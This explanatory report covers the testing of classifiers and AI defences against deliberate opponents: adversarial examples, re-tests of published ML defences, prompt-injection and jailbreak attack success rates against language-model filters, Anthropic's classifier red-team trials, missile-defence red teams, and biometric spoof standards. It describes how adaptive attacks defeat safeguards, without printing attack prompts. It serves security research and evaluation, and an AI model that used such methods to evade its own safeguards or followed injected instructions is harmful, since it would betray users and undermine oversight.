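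Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* quotes a book's account of Marines testing a robot. For six days the Marines walked around in front of the robot so that engineers could collect data and train its software. On the seventh day Root set them a game, which any Marine could win by touching the robot undetected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres. Two hid under a cardboard box, giggling the whole way. Another stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him as he advanced. Root said that none of the eight Marines was detected.

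DARPA (2018) confirms that Root, then an Army lieutenant colonel, managed the programme, called Squad X, and that Marines took part in its trials. The account of the game rests on Root's recollection. Futurism and Business Insider also reported it, but they relied on the same book. The story is plausible, and its important details are simple enough for Root to have remembered correctly.

The Marines didn't need to know how the software worked because they had supplied its training data, which showed people walking. They could guess that it would do badly on anything that looked very different, and a person can disguise a walk in countless ways. An attacker who wants to change a picture by one step per pixel has to find one direction among 150,528 dimensions, so he needs the gradient or many trials. Hiding under a box doesn't require this search. The robot's designers did not limit disguises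 to small changes, and a real enemy has no such limit either.

This was anti-simulation, and the soldiers lost little by it, because the robot they somersaulted towards wasn't going to shoot. A human guard would have noticed a moving box even without knowing what was inside. The software apparently detected only people, so it ignored a moving box just as it would a parked car. An alarm triggered by any large moving object would have been harder to evade, because anyone trying to touch the robot has to cross the ground in front of it. Dogs and passing cars would also have set off that alarm.

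Scharre warned that the result didn't indicate what such systems could do in 2023, and recognisers have improved a great deal since. A modern one, trained on far more varied pictures, would very likely spot a person doing somersaults. A person completely covered by a box is harder to spot, because the picture may show nothing human.

### What training and proof can guarantee

The best-known defence against adversarial examples is adversarial training, which Goodfellow and colleagues tried in 2014. Engineers set a limit on how far an attacker may change each pixel value. For every training picture, they search within that limit for the change that most increases the network's error, then train the network to give the right answer on the altered picture. They repeat this throughout training because each update to the network changes which alterations work best. The trained network resists the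 attacks its builders could find, but it isn't guaranteed to resist others.

Certified robustness replaces the search with a proof. In the linear example, no change of one step per value can lower the score by more than 5.9. A picture with a score of 6 is therefore safe against every such change, including ones nobody has thought of. For a deep network, one method starts with the range of values each pixel could take and calculates the range that could result at each layer. If the lowest possible score for the right class is still above the highest possible score for every other class, no change within the limit can alter the answer. The calculated ranges tend to widen from layer to layer, so the method fails to certify many pictures that are safe. Training a network to keep the ranges narrow usually makes it less accurate.

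RobustBench, a public leaderboard, compares defences on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes such as cats, ships and lorries. The attacker may change each value by up to 8 steps out of 255, about 3% of the full range. A standard set of attacks then tries to make the network fail on each picture. A copy of the leaderboard from April 2026 gives these figures:

| Network | Correct on unaltered pictures | Correct under attack |
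|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, published 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Highest-ranked network | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Certified network, published 2020 | 44.7% | 32.6% (32.2% proven) |

Someone choosing between the first and third networks by their accuracy on unaltered pictures would pick the one that fails on every picture under attack. Defences have improved since 2018 and now reduce ordinary accuracy very little, though this took a large network and 300 million additional synthetic pictures. The best network's error rate still rises from 6.3% to 26.3% under attack. An opponent who can prepare five unrelated objects and needs only one to pass would succeed about 78% of the time. The task also gets harder with more classes. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred, the top network scores 75.2% on unaltered pictures and 42.7% under attack.

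The 73.7% is an upper limit, because a better attack could lower it. The second-ranked network scored 75.3% against the standard attacks, which would have put it first, but another attack lowered this to 73.1%. Other defences have failed completely on re-testing. The certified network's 32.2% is a lower limit that no future attack can reduce, and its true robustness is between 32.2% and 32.6%. This guarantee comes with low accuracy, as the network gets more than half of the unaltered pictures wrong. Better certified networks may exist, because RobustBench concentrates on defences tested by attack and refers readers elsewhere for proofs.

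Both methods depend on the attacker staying within the limit. The roof decal in the linear example covered only a fortieth of the picture, but it needed changes of 39 steps per value, well outside a limit of 8. A cardboard box changes most of the pixels that showed a person, many by far more than 8 steps. In both cases, a certificate for small changes would still be mathematically correct, but it wouldn't apply to the picture the camera took.

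## Machine-learning defences re-tested by attackers who knew them

Between 2017 and 2025, four studies re-tested 44 published methods for protecting classifiers and language models from deliberate attack. Most of the inventors had reported good results. The re-testers worked out how each method operated and designed an attack against it. Only two of the 44 then performed as their inventors had claimed.

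Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, co-wrote all four studies, so they aren't four independent verdicts. But outsiders can check much of the work, because the three studies of image classifiers came with the attackers' code. The 2020 study's team also contacted the inventors of the thirteen defences it had attacked, and all but one group acknowledged that the attacks worked.

### Detectors that attackers had not tried to avoid

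By 2017, attempts to make neural networks classify adversarial examples correctly had mostly failed, and researchers had begun to build detectors that would reject these altered pictures instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined the ten detectors described in the first seven papers to propose them. They considered an attacker who didn't know the detector was there, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew how the defender had trained it but had no copy of it. Seven of the ten detectors came without code, so they rebuilt those from the descriptions.

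One detector was a second network trained to tell natural pictures from altered ones. On pictures of handwritten digits, it caught 98% of the altered ones when the attacker ignored it. When the attacker tried to fool both networks, every attempt succeeded, with changes only about a tenth larger than those used to fool the first network alone.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their inventors had reported, even against an attacker who didn't know about them, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger general-purpose attack. Against an attacker with full knowledge of the detectors, five gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped noticeably only on simple pictures.

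The best of the ten detectors ran each picture through the network about 30 times, switching off random parts each time, and rejected the picture if the answers varied too much. Its inventors' attacks had suggested that it caught 96% of altered digits, with fewer than 1% false alarms. It still caught 60% of the altered pictures in the first attack Carlini and Wagner designed for it. A less persistent tester might have stopped there and reported that the detector had survived an adaptive attack. Carlini and Wagner worked out why their search was performing poorly, gave it a different quantity to optimise, and succeeded 98% of the time. The detector did make attacks harder. On the tiny colour pictures of CIFAR-10, the changes had to be about five times as large, although people still couldn't see them.

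### Defences that hid the direction of attack

An attacker with a copy of a network usually follows its gradient, which shows how each pixel value affects the score. If the builders of the previous section's linear recogniser round its score to the nearest whole number, a tiny change to one pixel almost never alters the rounded score, so the gradient is zero and the attacker can't use it. The recogniser is no safer, because changing every value by one step in the right direction still lowers the underlying score by 5.9. An attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out when calculating the gradient.

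Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference that year. These were all the defences that claimed to resist an attacker with full access, except two that came with mathematical proofs. Seven of the nine hid the gradient, often without their inventors intending it. Some processed the picture in steps that had no usable gradient. Others made random changes, so the gradient from one run was a poor guide to the next. The researchers defeated six of the seven completely and the other in part.

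| Defence | Accuracy under attack, inventors' test | Accuracy under attack, re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse coding of pixel values | 50% | 0% |
| Coarse coding plus adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| Replacing the picture with a more typical one nearby | 46% | 9% |

The inventors of the random resizing defence had considered a stronger attack that allowed for many more of the possible random choices, but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Athalye and his co-authors carried it out by averaging the gradient over random choices.

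Two defences held up in the re-test: adversarial training and a variant of it. Adversarial training alone kept 47% accuracy. Adding the coarse coding reduced this to 30%, because the inventors had trained the combined network against a weak attack and it had learned to resist only that attack. The variant's inventors had used a strong attack themselves and claimed only 16% accuracy, and the re-test found 15%.

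The 47% has also held up fairly well, falling only to 44.0% on the leaderboard in the previous section. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes, however, that adversarial training works poorly on very large models and that proofs based on random noise typically cover only changes too small for people to notice.

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that a defence hides its gradient. One is that an attack sometimes fails even when it is allowed to change the picture without limit. Such an attack could replace the whole picture, so if it fails, the attack is faulty and the defence's good result is not evidence that it works. Other researchers began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence hid nothing. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argued in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that some defences hide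 the gradient without showing these signs, a possibility the original list had allowed for.

### Adaptive tests that stopped too soon

Researchers who proposed defences acted on some of this criticism. In 2017 almost none of them tested against attacks designed for their own defence, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined whether better tests had led to better defences. They chose thirteen defences, each based on a different idea, from three leading conferences and reported the results for all of them. Their attacks lowered the accuracy of every defence, using only techniques that other researchers had already published.

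Many inventors had tested their work with an attack that defeated an earlier defence, without adapting the attack to their own. Others hadn't let the attack search for long enough. One team had deliberately built a network with a useless gradient, and claimed 50.0% accuracy under attack when they combined it with adversarial training. They had tested it with attacks of 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and his co-authors took 100 steps, averaged the gradient over 20,000 slightly altered copies of the picture at each step, and reduced the accuracy to 0.16%. That took 2 million gradient calculations per picture instead of about 40, but a computer does them without supervision.

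Another team claimed that its detector caught 71.4% of altered pictures. In the re-test it caught none, so an altered picture was less likely to raise an alarm than an unaltered one.

A third network included so much randomness that it misread an unaltered picture of a digit between 5% and 10% of the time. An attacker could submit the same picture, unchanged, until the network made a mistake. At a 5% error rate, 45 submissions give him a 90% chance of at least one misreading. A benign test that submits each picture once would show this weakness only as an accuracy of about 95%.

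### A fixed list of attacks on language models

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, face two common kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user words a request to get an answer that the developer wants the model to withhold. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the model reads for its user, such as an email, to make the model act against the user's wishes.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-tested twelve defences against these attacks. Some added protective instructions to the model's input, others trained the model on known attacks, and the rest used separate filters or secret checks. Most of the inventors had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, usually after testing with a fixed list of old attacks or a general-purpose search program.

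The re-testers, who worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, wrote programs that proposed an attack, observed the result and revised the attack. For most of the defences, more than 90% of these attacks succeeded. The table gives results for prompt injection in 80 simulated office and travel tasks, with up to 800 tries per task. The two models are Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini.

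| Defence | Gemini, fixed attack | Gemini, adaptive attack | GPT-5 Mini, fixed attack | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (added instructions) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (added instructions) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
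| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (secret check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defence, so the test could not show which defence helped. No successes in 80 tasks means, with 95% confidence, that the fixed attack works less than 3.7% of the time. The adaptive attack, however, worked in 75% of tasks against the undefended model.

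Nasr and his co-authors concluded that added instructions gave no protection beyond the model's own. The Gemini results fit this conclusion, but Spotlighting reduced the attack success rate against GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%. That drop is larger than the choice of 80 tasks would normally produce by chance. The search program's results also varied from run to run, so the benefit may be smaller than it looks. The team expected more tries to break GPT-5 Mini too, but didn't show this.

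PIGuard looks like the strongest defence for Gemini, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. Protect AI caused the same drop.

The team also ran a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. People and the search program both attempted the same 29 combinations of task, model and defence. For each combination, at least one person succeeded, whereas the program succeeded on 69% of them. Much of the human advantage came from having many participants. Of the three people who attempted all 29, one succeeded on 75% and the other two did worse than the program.

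A single attempt by a person rarely worked. MELON cut the success rate of submissions against one version of Gemini from 11.1% to 0.4%, a factor of about 28. But at 0.4% per attempt, a thousand independent attempts have a 98% chance of at least one success, and one success is enough if the participant shares it.

The study left out defences that fix an assistant's plan of action before it reads any untrusted text. Hidden instructions in that text can't change the plan, so the attack would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen tasks. These defences don't need to detect an attack, but they suit only some kinds of work because an assistant often has to read an email before it can decide what to do about it.

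### Classifiers that held up under paid attack

The best evidence that a filter can resist determined attackers comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The company's classifiers read requests and answers and block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples that a language model writes from a list of permitted and forbidden subjects.

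Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, invited 405 people to attack an early version of the defence and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all forbidden questions in a field. They estimated from usage logs that participants spent between about 3,200 and 7,400 hours in total on the attacks. No report showed answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. When the judges required detail similar to an unguarded model's, nobody obtained answers to more than six.

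One report had seemed to succeed on all ten, but a software error had let through some text that the classifier had flagged. Sharma and his co-authors didn't count this against the classifier, which is fair, but a real attacker could have used the same error.

The version in this trial also refused far more requests than later ones. An improved version added only 0.38 percentage points to refusals in ordinary use, and in its developers' automated tests it blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. However, the human attackers had spent their thousands of hours on the earlier version, not the one with the low refusal rate.

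In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) reported further trials of eight questions each. They counted a serious failure whenever a single attack method got the model to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Version | Attempts | Serious failures | Methods that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
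| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Quick check of everything, fuller check of suspicious cases | 569,000 | 5 | none |
| Final version | about 198,000 | at most 1 | none |

The older design failed more often than the 2025 trial had suggested. Participants needed 27 hours on average to find a method that answered all eight questions. The design had a structural weakness because neither classifier received the request and the answer together. For the last two versions, "none" means that no method gave eight answers comparable to an unguarded model's, which may be stricter than the half-detail standard used for the first two.

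The final version had a low failure rate and refused few requests. When Anthropic ran it silently on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of exchanges. Some of those may have been real attacks, so it would have wrongly refused at most that share of harmless requests.

Its trial lasted a little over 1,700 hours, about one person's working year. There were also too few failures to rank the versions with confidence. If the first two versions were equally easy to break, a split at least this favourable to the newer one would occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

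The third version gives more reason for caution. Participants in the paid trial found no universal jailbreak in 569,000 attempts, but experts working outside it found some, using automated tools and considerable effort. The paper doesn't say whether anyone made a similar attempt on the final version. Its acknowledgements include the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, but it doesn't give their results, so all the published figures come from the developer.

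These trials also set the attacker a harder task than Nasr and colleagues did. A method that gets a full answer to each question 70% of the time, independently, would get full answers to all eight only about 6% of the time. The stricter standard suits Anthropic's purpose, which is to stop someone without expertise from getting reliable help through every step of making a weapon. It would be a poor standard for an assistant with access to a bank account, because a single successful attack could empty the account.

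A successful jailbreak may also leave the attacker with a less useful model. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 under two attacks of the kind that had worked against the older classifiers. Its score on a difficult multiple-choice science test, where guessing would give about 25%, fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. Faking some of the features in the first section carried a similar penalty. But the drop varied a good deal between the two attacks, and the researchers expected attackers to find methods that reduce the model's performance less.

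### How realistic is an attacker who knows everything?

In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) call the assumption that an attacker has full knowledge "frequently unrealistic" for classifiers reachable only over the internet. Their defence misdirects an attacker's search by adjusting the confidence scores the classifier returns, while leaving the top answer unchanged. They report that it greatly reduced the success of several attacks, including adaptive ones, with no loss of accuracy.

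Like the defences that failed in 2018, this one hides a signal, but an attacker without a copy of the classifier can't calculate the true gradient. He can instead ignore the scores and use only the top answer, which the defence never changes. These attacks usually need more queries, but Tramèr and colleagues noted that they can do as well as gradient attacks if run long enough.

The re-tests also provide some evidence about the effect of secrecy, which made attacks harder but seldom stopped them. In 2017, an attacker without a copy of the best detector trained a substitute on different pictures of digits and designed his attack against that. The attack worked on the real detector 90% of the time, or 98% with changes 15% larger. The 2025 search program beat MELON, which was guarding a model from Meta, in 76% of tasks without information about the defence and in 95% with full details. The contest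 participants beat every defence without knowing whether one was present.

The attackers also succeeded within a limited number of attempts. In the tasks where the search program succeeded, the median number of tries before its first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence. The Anthropic classifiers were much harder to break, but attackers who broke the earlier versions took tens of hours, up to 100.

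Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence worked, not how long it would last. They accept that the computing an attack requires can protect a system, as in cryptography, where breaking a good code would take more than anyone has. But they wouldn't call a defence secure if a cluster of ordinary processors could defeat it in a day. That standard makes sense where one successful attack could do great harm. It matters less for a filter against casual misuse, where most attackers would give up long before a day was up, and the researchers say that filters are useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

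A company can also limit attempts by closing accounts that keep triggering its filter. At the 0.4% success rate in the MELON example, an attacker who loses his account after 20 attempts has about an 8% chance of succeeding. If he can open 100 accounts, he is almost certain to succeed, so closing accounts helps only to the extent that the company can stop him from opening more.

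## How to test a discriminator against a deliberate opponent

Most inventors of the machine-learning defences in the previous section had tested their work, yet their tests missed weaknesses that other attackers then found. A more reliable test needs people who try hard to defeat the system and have no stake in its passing. The Union of Concerned Scientists spent a chapter of its 2000 study on how the Pentagon could arrange this for missile defence, and an international standard sets similar rules for fingerprint and face scanners. Together with the earlier cases, they suggest this procedure:

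1. Write the threat model: what the opponent wants, knows, can change and can afford.
2. List the features the discriminator uses, and estimate what it would cost the opponent to fake each one.
3. Have an independent red team, a group whose job is to defeat the system, build countermeasures.
4. Keep the appearance of the countermeasures from the developers until after the test.
5. Test each kind of countermeasure separately.
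6. Report the worst result beside the average.
7. Repeat the test after every fix.

### What the opponent can do and afford

For American weapons, the first step produces a classified document that sets out the threats a system must handle. If the document describes a weak opponent, a system can pass every test and still be useless against a strong one. The Union of Concerned Scientists suspected that the document for the 2000 missile defence plan had this fault, because officials described a target with one easily recognised balloon as "more than representative of the threat".

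A threat model can't rely on intelligence alone, because a country may hide its decoys or develop them after the defence is in place. The study therefore recommended that the Pentagon assume any countermeasure the opponent had the skill and materials to build, whether or not anyone had seen it. The threat model still needs a limit on cost, because an opponent with unlimited money could put a real warhead in every balloon, and no discriminator would help against that.

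The list of features shows where to look for weaknesses. Suppose a bank's software uses a phone camera to check that a customer is really there, and it recognises a printed photo partly by its edges and the fingers holding it. An opponent can remove both clues just by holding the photo closer. Testers can estimate how much this kind of faking would raise the error rates by rerunning an ordinary test without the features that are easy to fake. In the first section's example with two features, removing the easily faked one raises the error rates from 1.7% to 6.7%, and the higher figure is the better guide to performance against an opponent.

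### Beginners with catalogue parts

In the 1990s, the Pentagon's missile defence organisation set up a red team near Albuquerque called the Countermeasures Hands-On Program, or CHOP. It followed a 1992 recommendation by the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers. CHOP concentrated on shorter-range missiles at first, though some of its later work also applied to the national system.

CHOP's teams had to physically build countermeasures. The members were young scientists, engineers and officers with no special training in missile defence, who worked from published literature and parts that anyone could buy. A project usually lasted nine to twelve months, and some went from an idea to a flight test within that time. This kind of intelligence is wryly called TRYINT, because analysts learn what a country could build by trying to build it themselves. CHOP found that submunitions, many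 small warheads released early in the flight, were a serious threat to American defences against shorter-range missiles.

The Air Force started a similar programme for satellites and other space systems in 1999. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes teams of four young officers who spent four months looking for a weakness, using the internet, public libraries and the telephone. *Group chops away at space system's weaknesses*, an Air Force article (Kleiman, 2006), reports that the teams achieved their objectives "more often than not". The article doesn't define the objectives precisely, so this isn't a measured rate of defeating real systems.

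Using beginners makes a red team's successes more informative than its failures. If people without experience can defeat a sensor within a year using catalogue parts, a foreign weapons laboratory probably can too, but the laboratory might succeed even where they fail. CHOP's rules barred its teams from consulting outside engineers, although any country able to build a long-range missile would have experienced engineers. Most participants also left after one project, so the programme never built up its own expertise. A second team with full knowledge of the discriminator and several years to work would give a better idea of the worst case.

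### Who controls the red team

CHOP belonged to the organisation developing the defence. That organisation chose CHOP's staff, directed its work and funded it, which the Union of Concerned Scientists saw as a conflict of interest. Managers and senior officials judged the test programme by whether interceptors hit their targets, so a good countermeasure could make the programme look like a failure. In 1996 the Defense Science Board found that the programme as a whole made too little use of the red teams' work. The organisation planned to cut CHOP's budget from about $4.5 million in fiscal 1999 to $3.3 million the following year.

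The study proposed moving the red team to an agency such as DARPA, which had the technical skill and didn't answer to the missile defence organisation. But a red team has its own bias, because it looks good when the system fails, and it may propose countermeasures that no real opponent could build. The study therefore also proposed a referee, and suggested that the Pentagon's test office could do much of this work, with a permanent outside panel to review the tests.

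Decision-makers can reject an independent test office's advice. The test office had recommended five more flight tests before the THAAD missile defence moved to its next stage of development. The missile defence organisation refused, calling this "not logistically possible". In 1999 the House of Representatives passed a measure that would have let the Secretary of Defense approve production of the national system before it had completed its operational tests, but Congress dropped it from the final bill.

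In missile defence, the developer has kept control of the test targets. The Missile Defense Agency's *Targets and Countermeasures*, a web page archived in 2012, says that one of the agency's own programme directors oversees the design of the targets and countermeasures for its tests. Testing of aircraft protection is more independent, because the test office's Center for Countermeasures supplies simulated missile threats for trials of other organisations' equipment. DOT&E reports 14 such tests of aircraft and vehicle protection in fiscal 2023.

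### Keeping the answers from the developers

The red team should know as much as possible about the discriminator, while the developers should know nothing about the countermeasures beyond the threat model. Otherwise the developers may, even unintentionally, build a system that recognises little except the test objects, as the AIM-9P's designers apparently did with American flares.

The Union of Concerned Scientists compared the missile tests to telling someone that the warhead is red and the decoys are blue, then asking him to point to the warhead. In an extreme case, a 1991 test of an earlier interceptor called ERIS, two balloons flew tethered on either side of a mock warhead. The operators specified in advance which of the three objects the interceptor should hit, based on their positions, so it hit the mock warhead without having to discriminate.

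Developers do need to see the countermeasures eventually, because they can't fix a weakness they don't understand. But once they have seen one, a good result against it is no longer evidence that the system can handle surprises. The red team can keep the old countermeasure in later tests to check that the fix still works, but it also has to build new ones. The programme therefore needs to keep paying for new decoys rather than buy one set and use it for ten years.

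### How many successes are enough

A system that stops every attack in a series of tests may have been lucky. If its true success rate were 85%, it would have a 5.4% chance of stopping 18 attacks in a row (0.85¹⁸ = 0.054) and a 4.6% chance of stopping 19. A tester who wants 95% confidence that the rate is at least 85% therefore needs 19 successes in a row.

The Union of Concerned Scientists gave the number as 18 because it defines confidence differently. Its method treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before the tests, then uses the results to calculate the probability that the rate is above 85%. After 18 successes, this probability is 1 − 0.85¹⁹, or 95.4%. Both methods are common, and one test more or less hardly matters, but failures matter much more. If the system fails three times, the tester needs 47 successes in 50 tests to support the same claim.

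The number of tests needed rises quickly with the standard. To show with 95% confidence that its success rate is at least 95%, the system needs 59 successes in a row, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Five kinds of countermeasure need 59 tests each, or 295 in all. The tester doesn't have to add more tests to allow for five chances of error, because the system must pass all five series, and if its true rate against any one countermeasure is below 95%, it has less than a 5% chance of passing that series.

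A good system can easily fail such a strict test. If it stops 99% of attacks of every kind, it has only about a 5% chance of stopping 295 in a row. The tester can allow up to three failures per countermeasure by running 153 tests of each. This raises the system's chance of passing all five series to about 70%, but it takes 765 tests in total.

For missile defence, the Union of Concerned Scientists suggested at least 100 intercept tests at about $50 million each, or $5 billion in total. That is close to the 95 tests needed to test against five countermeasures 19 times each. But 19 tests only support a claim that a single interceptor works at least 85% of the time. The Pentagon required 95% for the whole system, which it hoped to reach by firing four interceptors at each target.

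If four interceptors each work 85% of the time and fail independently, together they would destroy their target 99.95% of the time. If a countermeasure that fools one fools them all, the figure stays at 85%. According to the study, independence was doubtful because all the interceptors were of the same type. Testing the complete system 59 times against each of five countermeasures would cost nearly $15 billion at the same price per test, and more if each test used four interceptors. That may be too much to spend, but without those tests the Pentagon should drop its claim of 95% confidence.

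### The average and the worst result

Suppose a system stops 99% of attacks with each of four countermeasures and 10% of attacks with a fifth. Its average of 81.2% is the right figure for an opponent who picks a countermeasure at random. An opponent who knows about the fifth will use it every time, and the system will stop 10% of his attacks. Firing four times at each target would raise this to 34% if the shots failed independently, but would leave it at 10% if they failed together.

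A long list of easy successes can hide a failure that matters. The Navy called a test of its LEAP interceptor "a clear success" because it had met 42 of 43 objectives, or 98%, even though the interceptor missed its target.

Engineers will naturally work on defeating the fifth countermeasure next. Suppose their fix raises the system's success against it from 10% to 95% but lowers its success against one of the others from 99% to 60%. The average success rate rises to 90.4%, and a test of the fifth countermeasure alone would look excellent, but an opponent would switch to the one that now works 40% of the time. Testers therefore have to repeat every series after a fix, and the red team needs time to study the new version.

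A test series with five countermeasures provides no evidence about a sixth that nobody built, whether the series has 295 tests or 295,000. The benign test in the first section has the same limitation. To apply the results to the sixth, the tester would have to assume that it resembles the others, and the opponent has every reason to make it different.

Biologists can estimate the chance that their next catch will be a new species from the number of species they have caught only once. If 200 catches include ten such species, the chance is roughly 10 in 200, or 5%. A red team can apply the same calculation to its own ideas to judge whether it is running out of them, but the result predicts only that team's next idea. A team with different skills may think of something new immediately, so hiring a second red team can be more useful than giving the first one more time.

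### A standard for fake faces and fingers

An attacker can try to fool a fingerprint scanner with a moulded rubber finger, or a face scanner with a mask or photo. The current standard for testing defences against such attacks, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), treats each recipe for making a fake as a separate "species". Its main measure is the share of fakes of a single species that the system accepts as real. Another measure is the same share for the most successful species available to an attacker with a given level of knowledge, skill, resources and motivation. Testers also report how often the system rejects honest users.

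The standard illustrates the reason with two systems, each tested with ten species of fake. The first detects every fake of nine species and none of the tenth, so it detects 90% overall. The second detects 85% of every species. The standard rates the second higher in a security analysis, because an attacker who learned about the tenth species could get past the first system every time. If something else kept attackers from using the tenth species, the first system would be better. The second is hardly safe either, since an attacker allowed three independent tries would get past it 39% of the time.

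The standard also describes how little a test can cover. Fingerprint fakes can vary in material, age, moisture, thickness and temperature, so it is easy to list tens of thousands of species of fake. Testing them properly would take hundreds of thousands of attempts, and the results still wouldn't apply to a new material. A more skilled tester may also succeed more often with the same recipe, so a low acceptance rate shows that the fake can work but not how well it would work for someone else. For security tests, the standard suggests assuming that the attacker always makes the best possible fake.

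The lists of attacks used in certification have to change as attacks do. The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that certifies login technology, added deepfake video to two of the attack levels in its *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), according to the document's revision history.

NIST applied many of these rules in early 2023, when it tested 82 programs from 45 developers on about 20,000 pictures of attacks and 21,000 of honest users (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*). NIST kept the pictures on its own computers and did not tell developers which attacks it would use, to discourage them from tuning their programs to the test. Afterwards it disclosed only the kinds of attack that several developers could already detect.

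The table gives results for evasion, in which a person tries not to be recognised. Each program's threshold allows false alarms on 1% of honest users, and each row gives the result of whichever program did best on that attack.

| Kind of attack | Pictures | Lowest miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Protective face mask | 1,209 | 0% |
| Undisclosed, type 5 | 256 | 0% |
| Photo or screen, edges and hands usually visible | 1,417 | 0.9% |
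| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 5% |
| Undisclosed, type 9 | 6,473 | 5.2% |
| Photo or screen, zoomed in | 1,417 | 6% |
| Undisclosed, type 2 | 105 | 12% |
| Undisclosed, type 1 | 3,310 | 13% |
| Undisclosed, type 7 | 4,629 | 14% |
| Undisclosed, type 4 | 619 | 62% |

If NIST had pooled all the pictures, these results would give a miss rate of about 10%. Type 4 would barely have affected that total because it supplied only 3% of the pictures, a share that depends on NIST's collection and not on what attackers prefer. Any single program would also miss more than 10%, because different programs did best on different attacks. When set to miss only 1% of type 4 attacks, the best program at that setting raised false alarms on 19% of honest users.

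The two rows for photos show how an attacker can benefit from a change that costs nothing. The lowest miss rate rose from 0.9% to 6% once the edges of the photo and the hands holding it were out of view. On most of the evasion attacks, adding the scores of four of the more accurate programs worked better than using the best single program.

These tests were still easier than a real attack in one respect: nobody designed the attacks to defeat these 82 programs or revised them after seeing the results. The attacks came from public descriptions and an existing collection of pictures. *FATE*, a set of NIST slides (Hanaoka, 2025), describes the agency's face tests as independent, repeatable and fair, with data kept from developers. To be repeatable, every program must be tested on the same pictures, whereas an adaptive red team would prepare different attacks for each program. A buyer would want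 both kinds of test, the first to compare products and the second to find out how the chosen product fails.

### A spam filter and a spammer as players in a game

Email filters face new attacks every day, so engineers can keep testing a filter after they put it into service. Dalvi and colleagues used spam to test their mathematical model of a classifier and an opponent that respond to each other.

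The study started with a naive Bayes filter, a standard type at the time. The filter estimates how much more often each word occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, then multiplies these ratios as though the words occurred independently. This makes it easy to fool, because a spammer who adds 20 words that are each ten times as common in legitimate mail as in spam reduces the calculated odds of spam by a factor of 10²⁰.

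The experiment used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages sent to the list. In the model, the spammer gained 20 points for each message that got through and lost one point for each word he added, so he would add up to 20 words. In a second version, the penalty depended on the number of letters added, and he would add up to about 200. In a third, he could only replace words with synonyms, losing one point for each replacement.

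The researchers then built a filter designed to counter these tricks. For each incoming message, the filter calculated which spam messages a spammer could have altered to produce it, and added up their probabilities. A message that looked innocent only because it contained a few very innocent words was therefore treated as suspicious.

| Spammer's method | Filter | Spam missed, of 481 | False alarms, of 2,412 |
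|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary | 94 | 2 |
| Adding words | Ordinary | 481 | 2 |
| Adding words | Adversary-aware | 93 | 0 |
| Adding words, cost by length | Ordinary | 477 | 2 |
| Adding words, cost by length | Adversary-aware | 94 | 0 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | Ordinary | 408 | 2 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | Adversary-aware | 164 | 1 |

Adding words to spam defeated the ordinary filter completely, but the new filter did as well on the altered spam as the ordinary one had done on unaltered spam. The trick was probably unusually powerful because the test used messages from a linguistics list, whose members share many specialised words that rarely appear in spam. Replacing words with synonyms was harder for the new filter to handle, although it had helped the spammer less against the ordinary one.

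The new filter's good results depend on the spammer disguising every message that the old filter would have caught, whenever he can. The filter's formula is based on this assumption, so if a message he could have disguised still looks like ordinary spam, the filter classifies it as legitimate. This helps to explain the lower number of false alarms, but the new filter would also have passed the 387 messages that the old one caught if the spammer had sent them unaltered. The spammer in this experiment never tried that because he designed his attack against the old filter.

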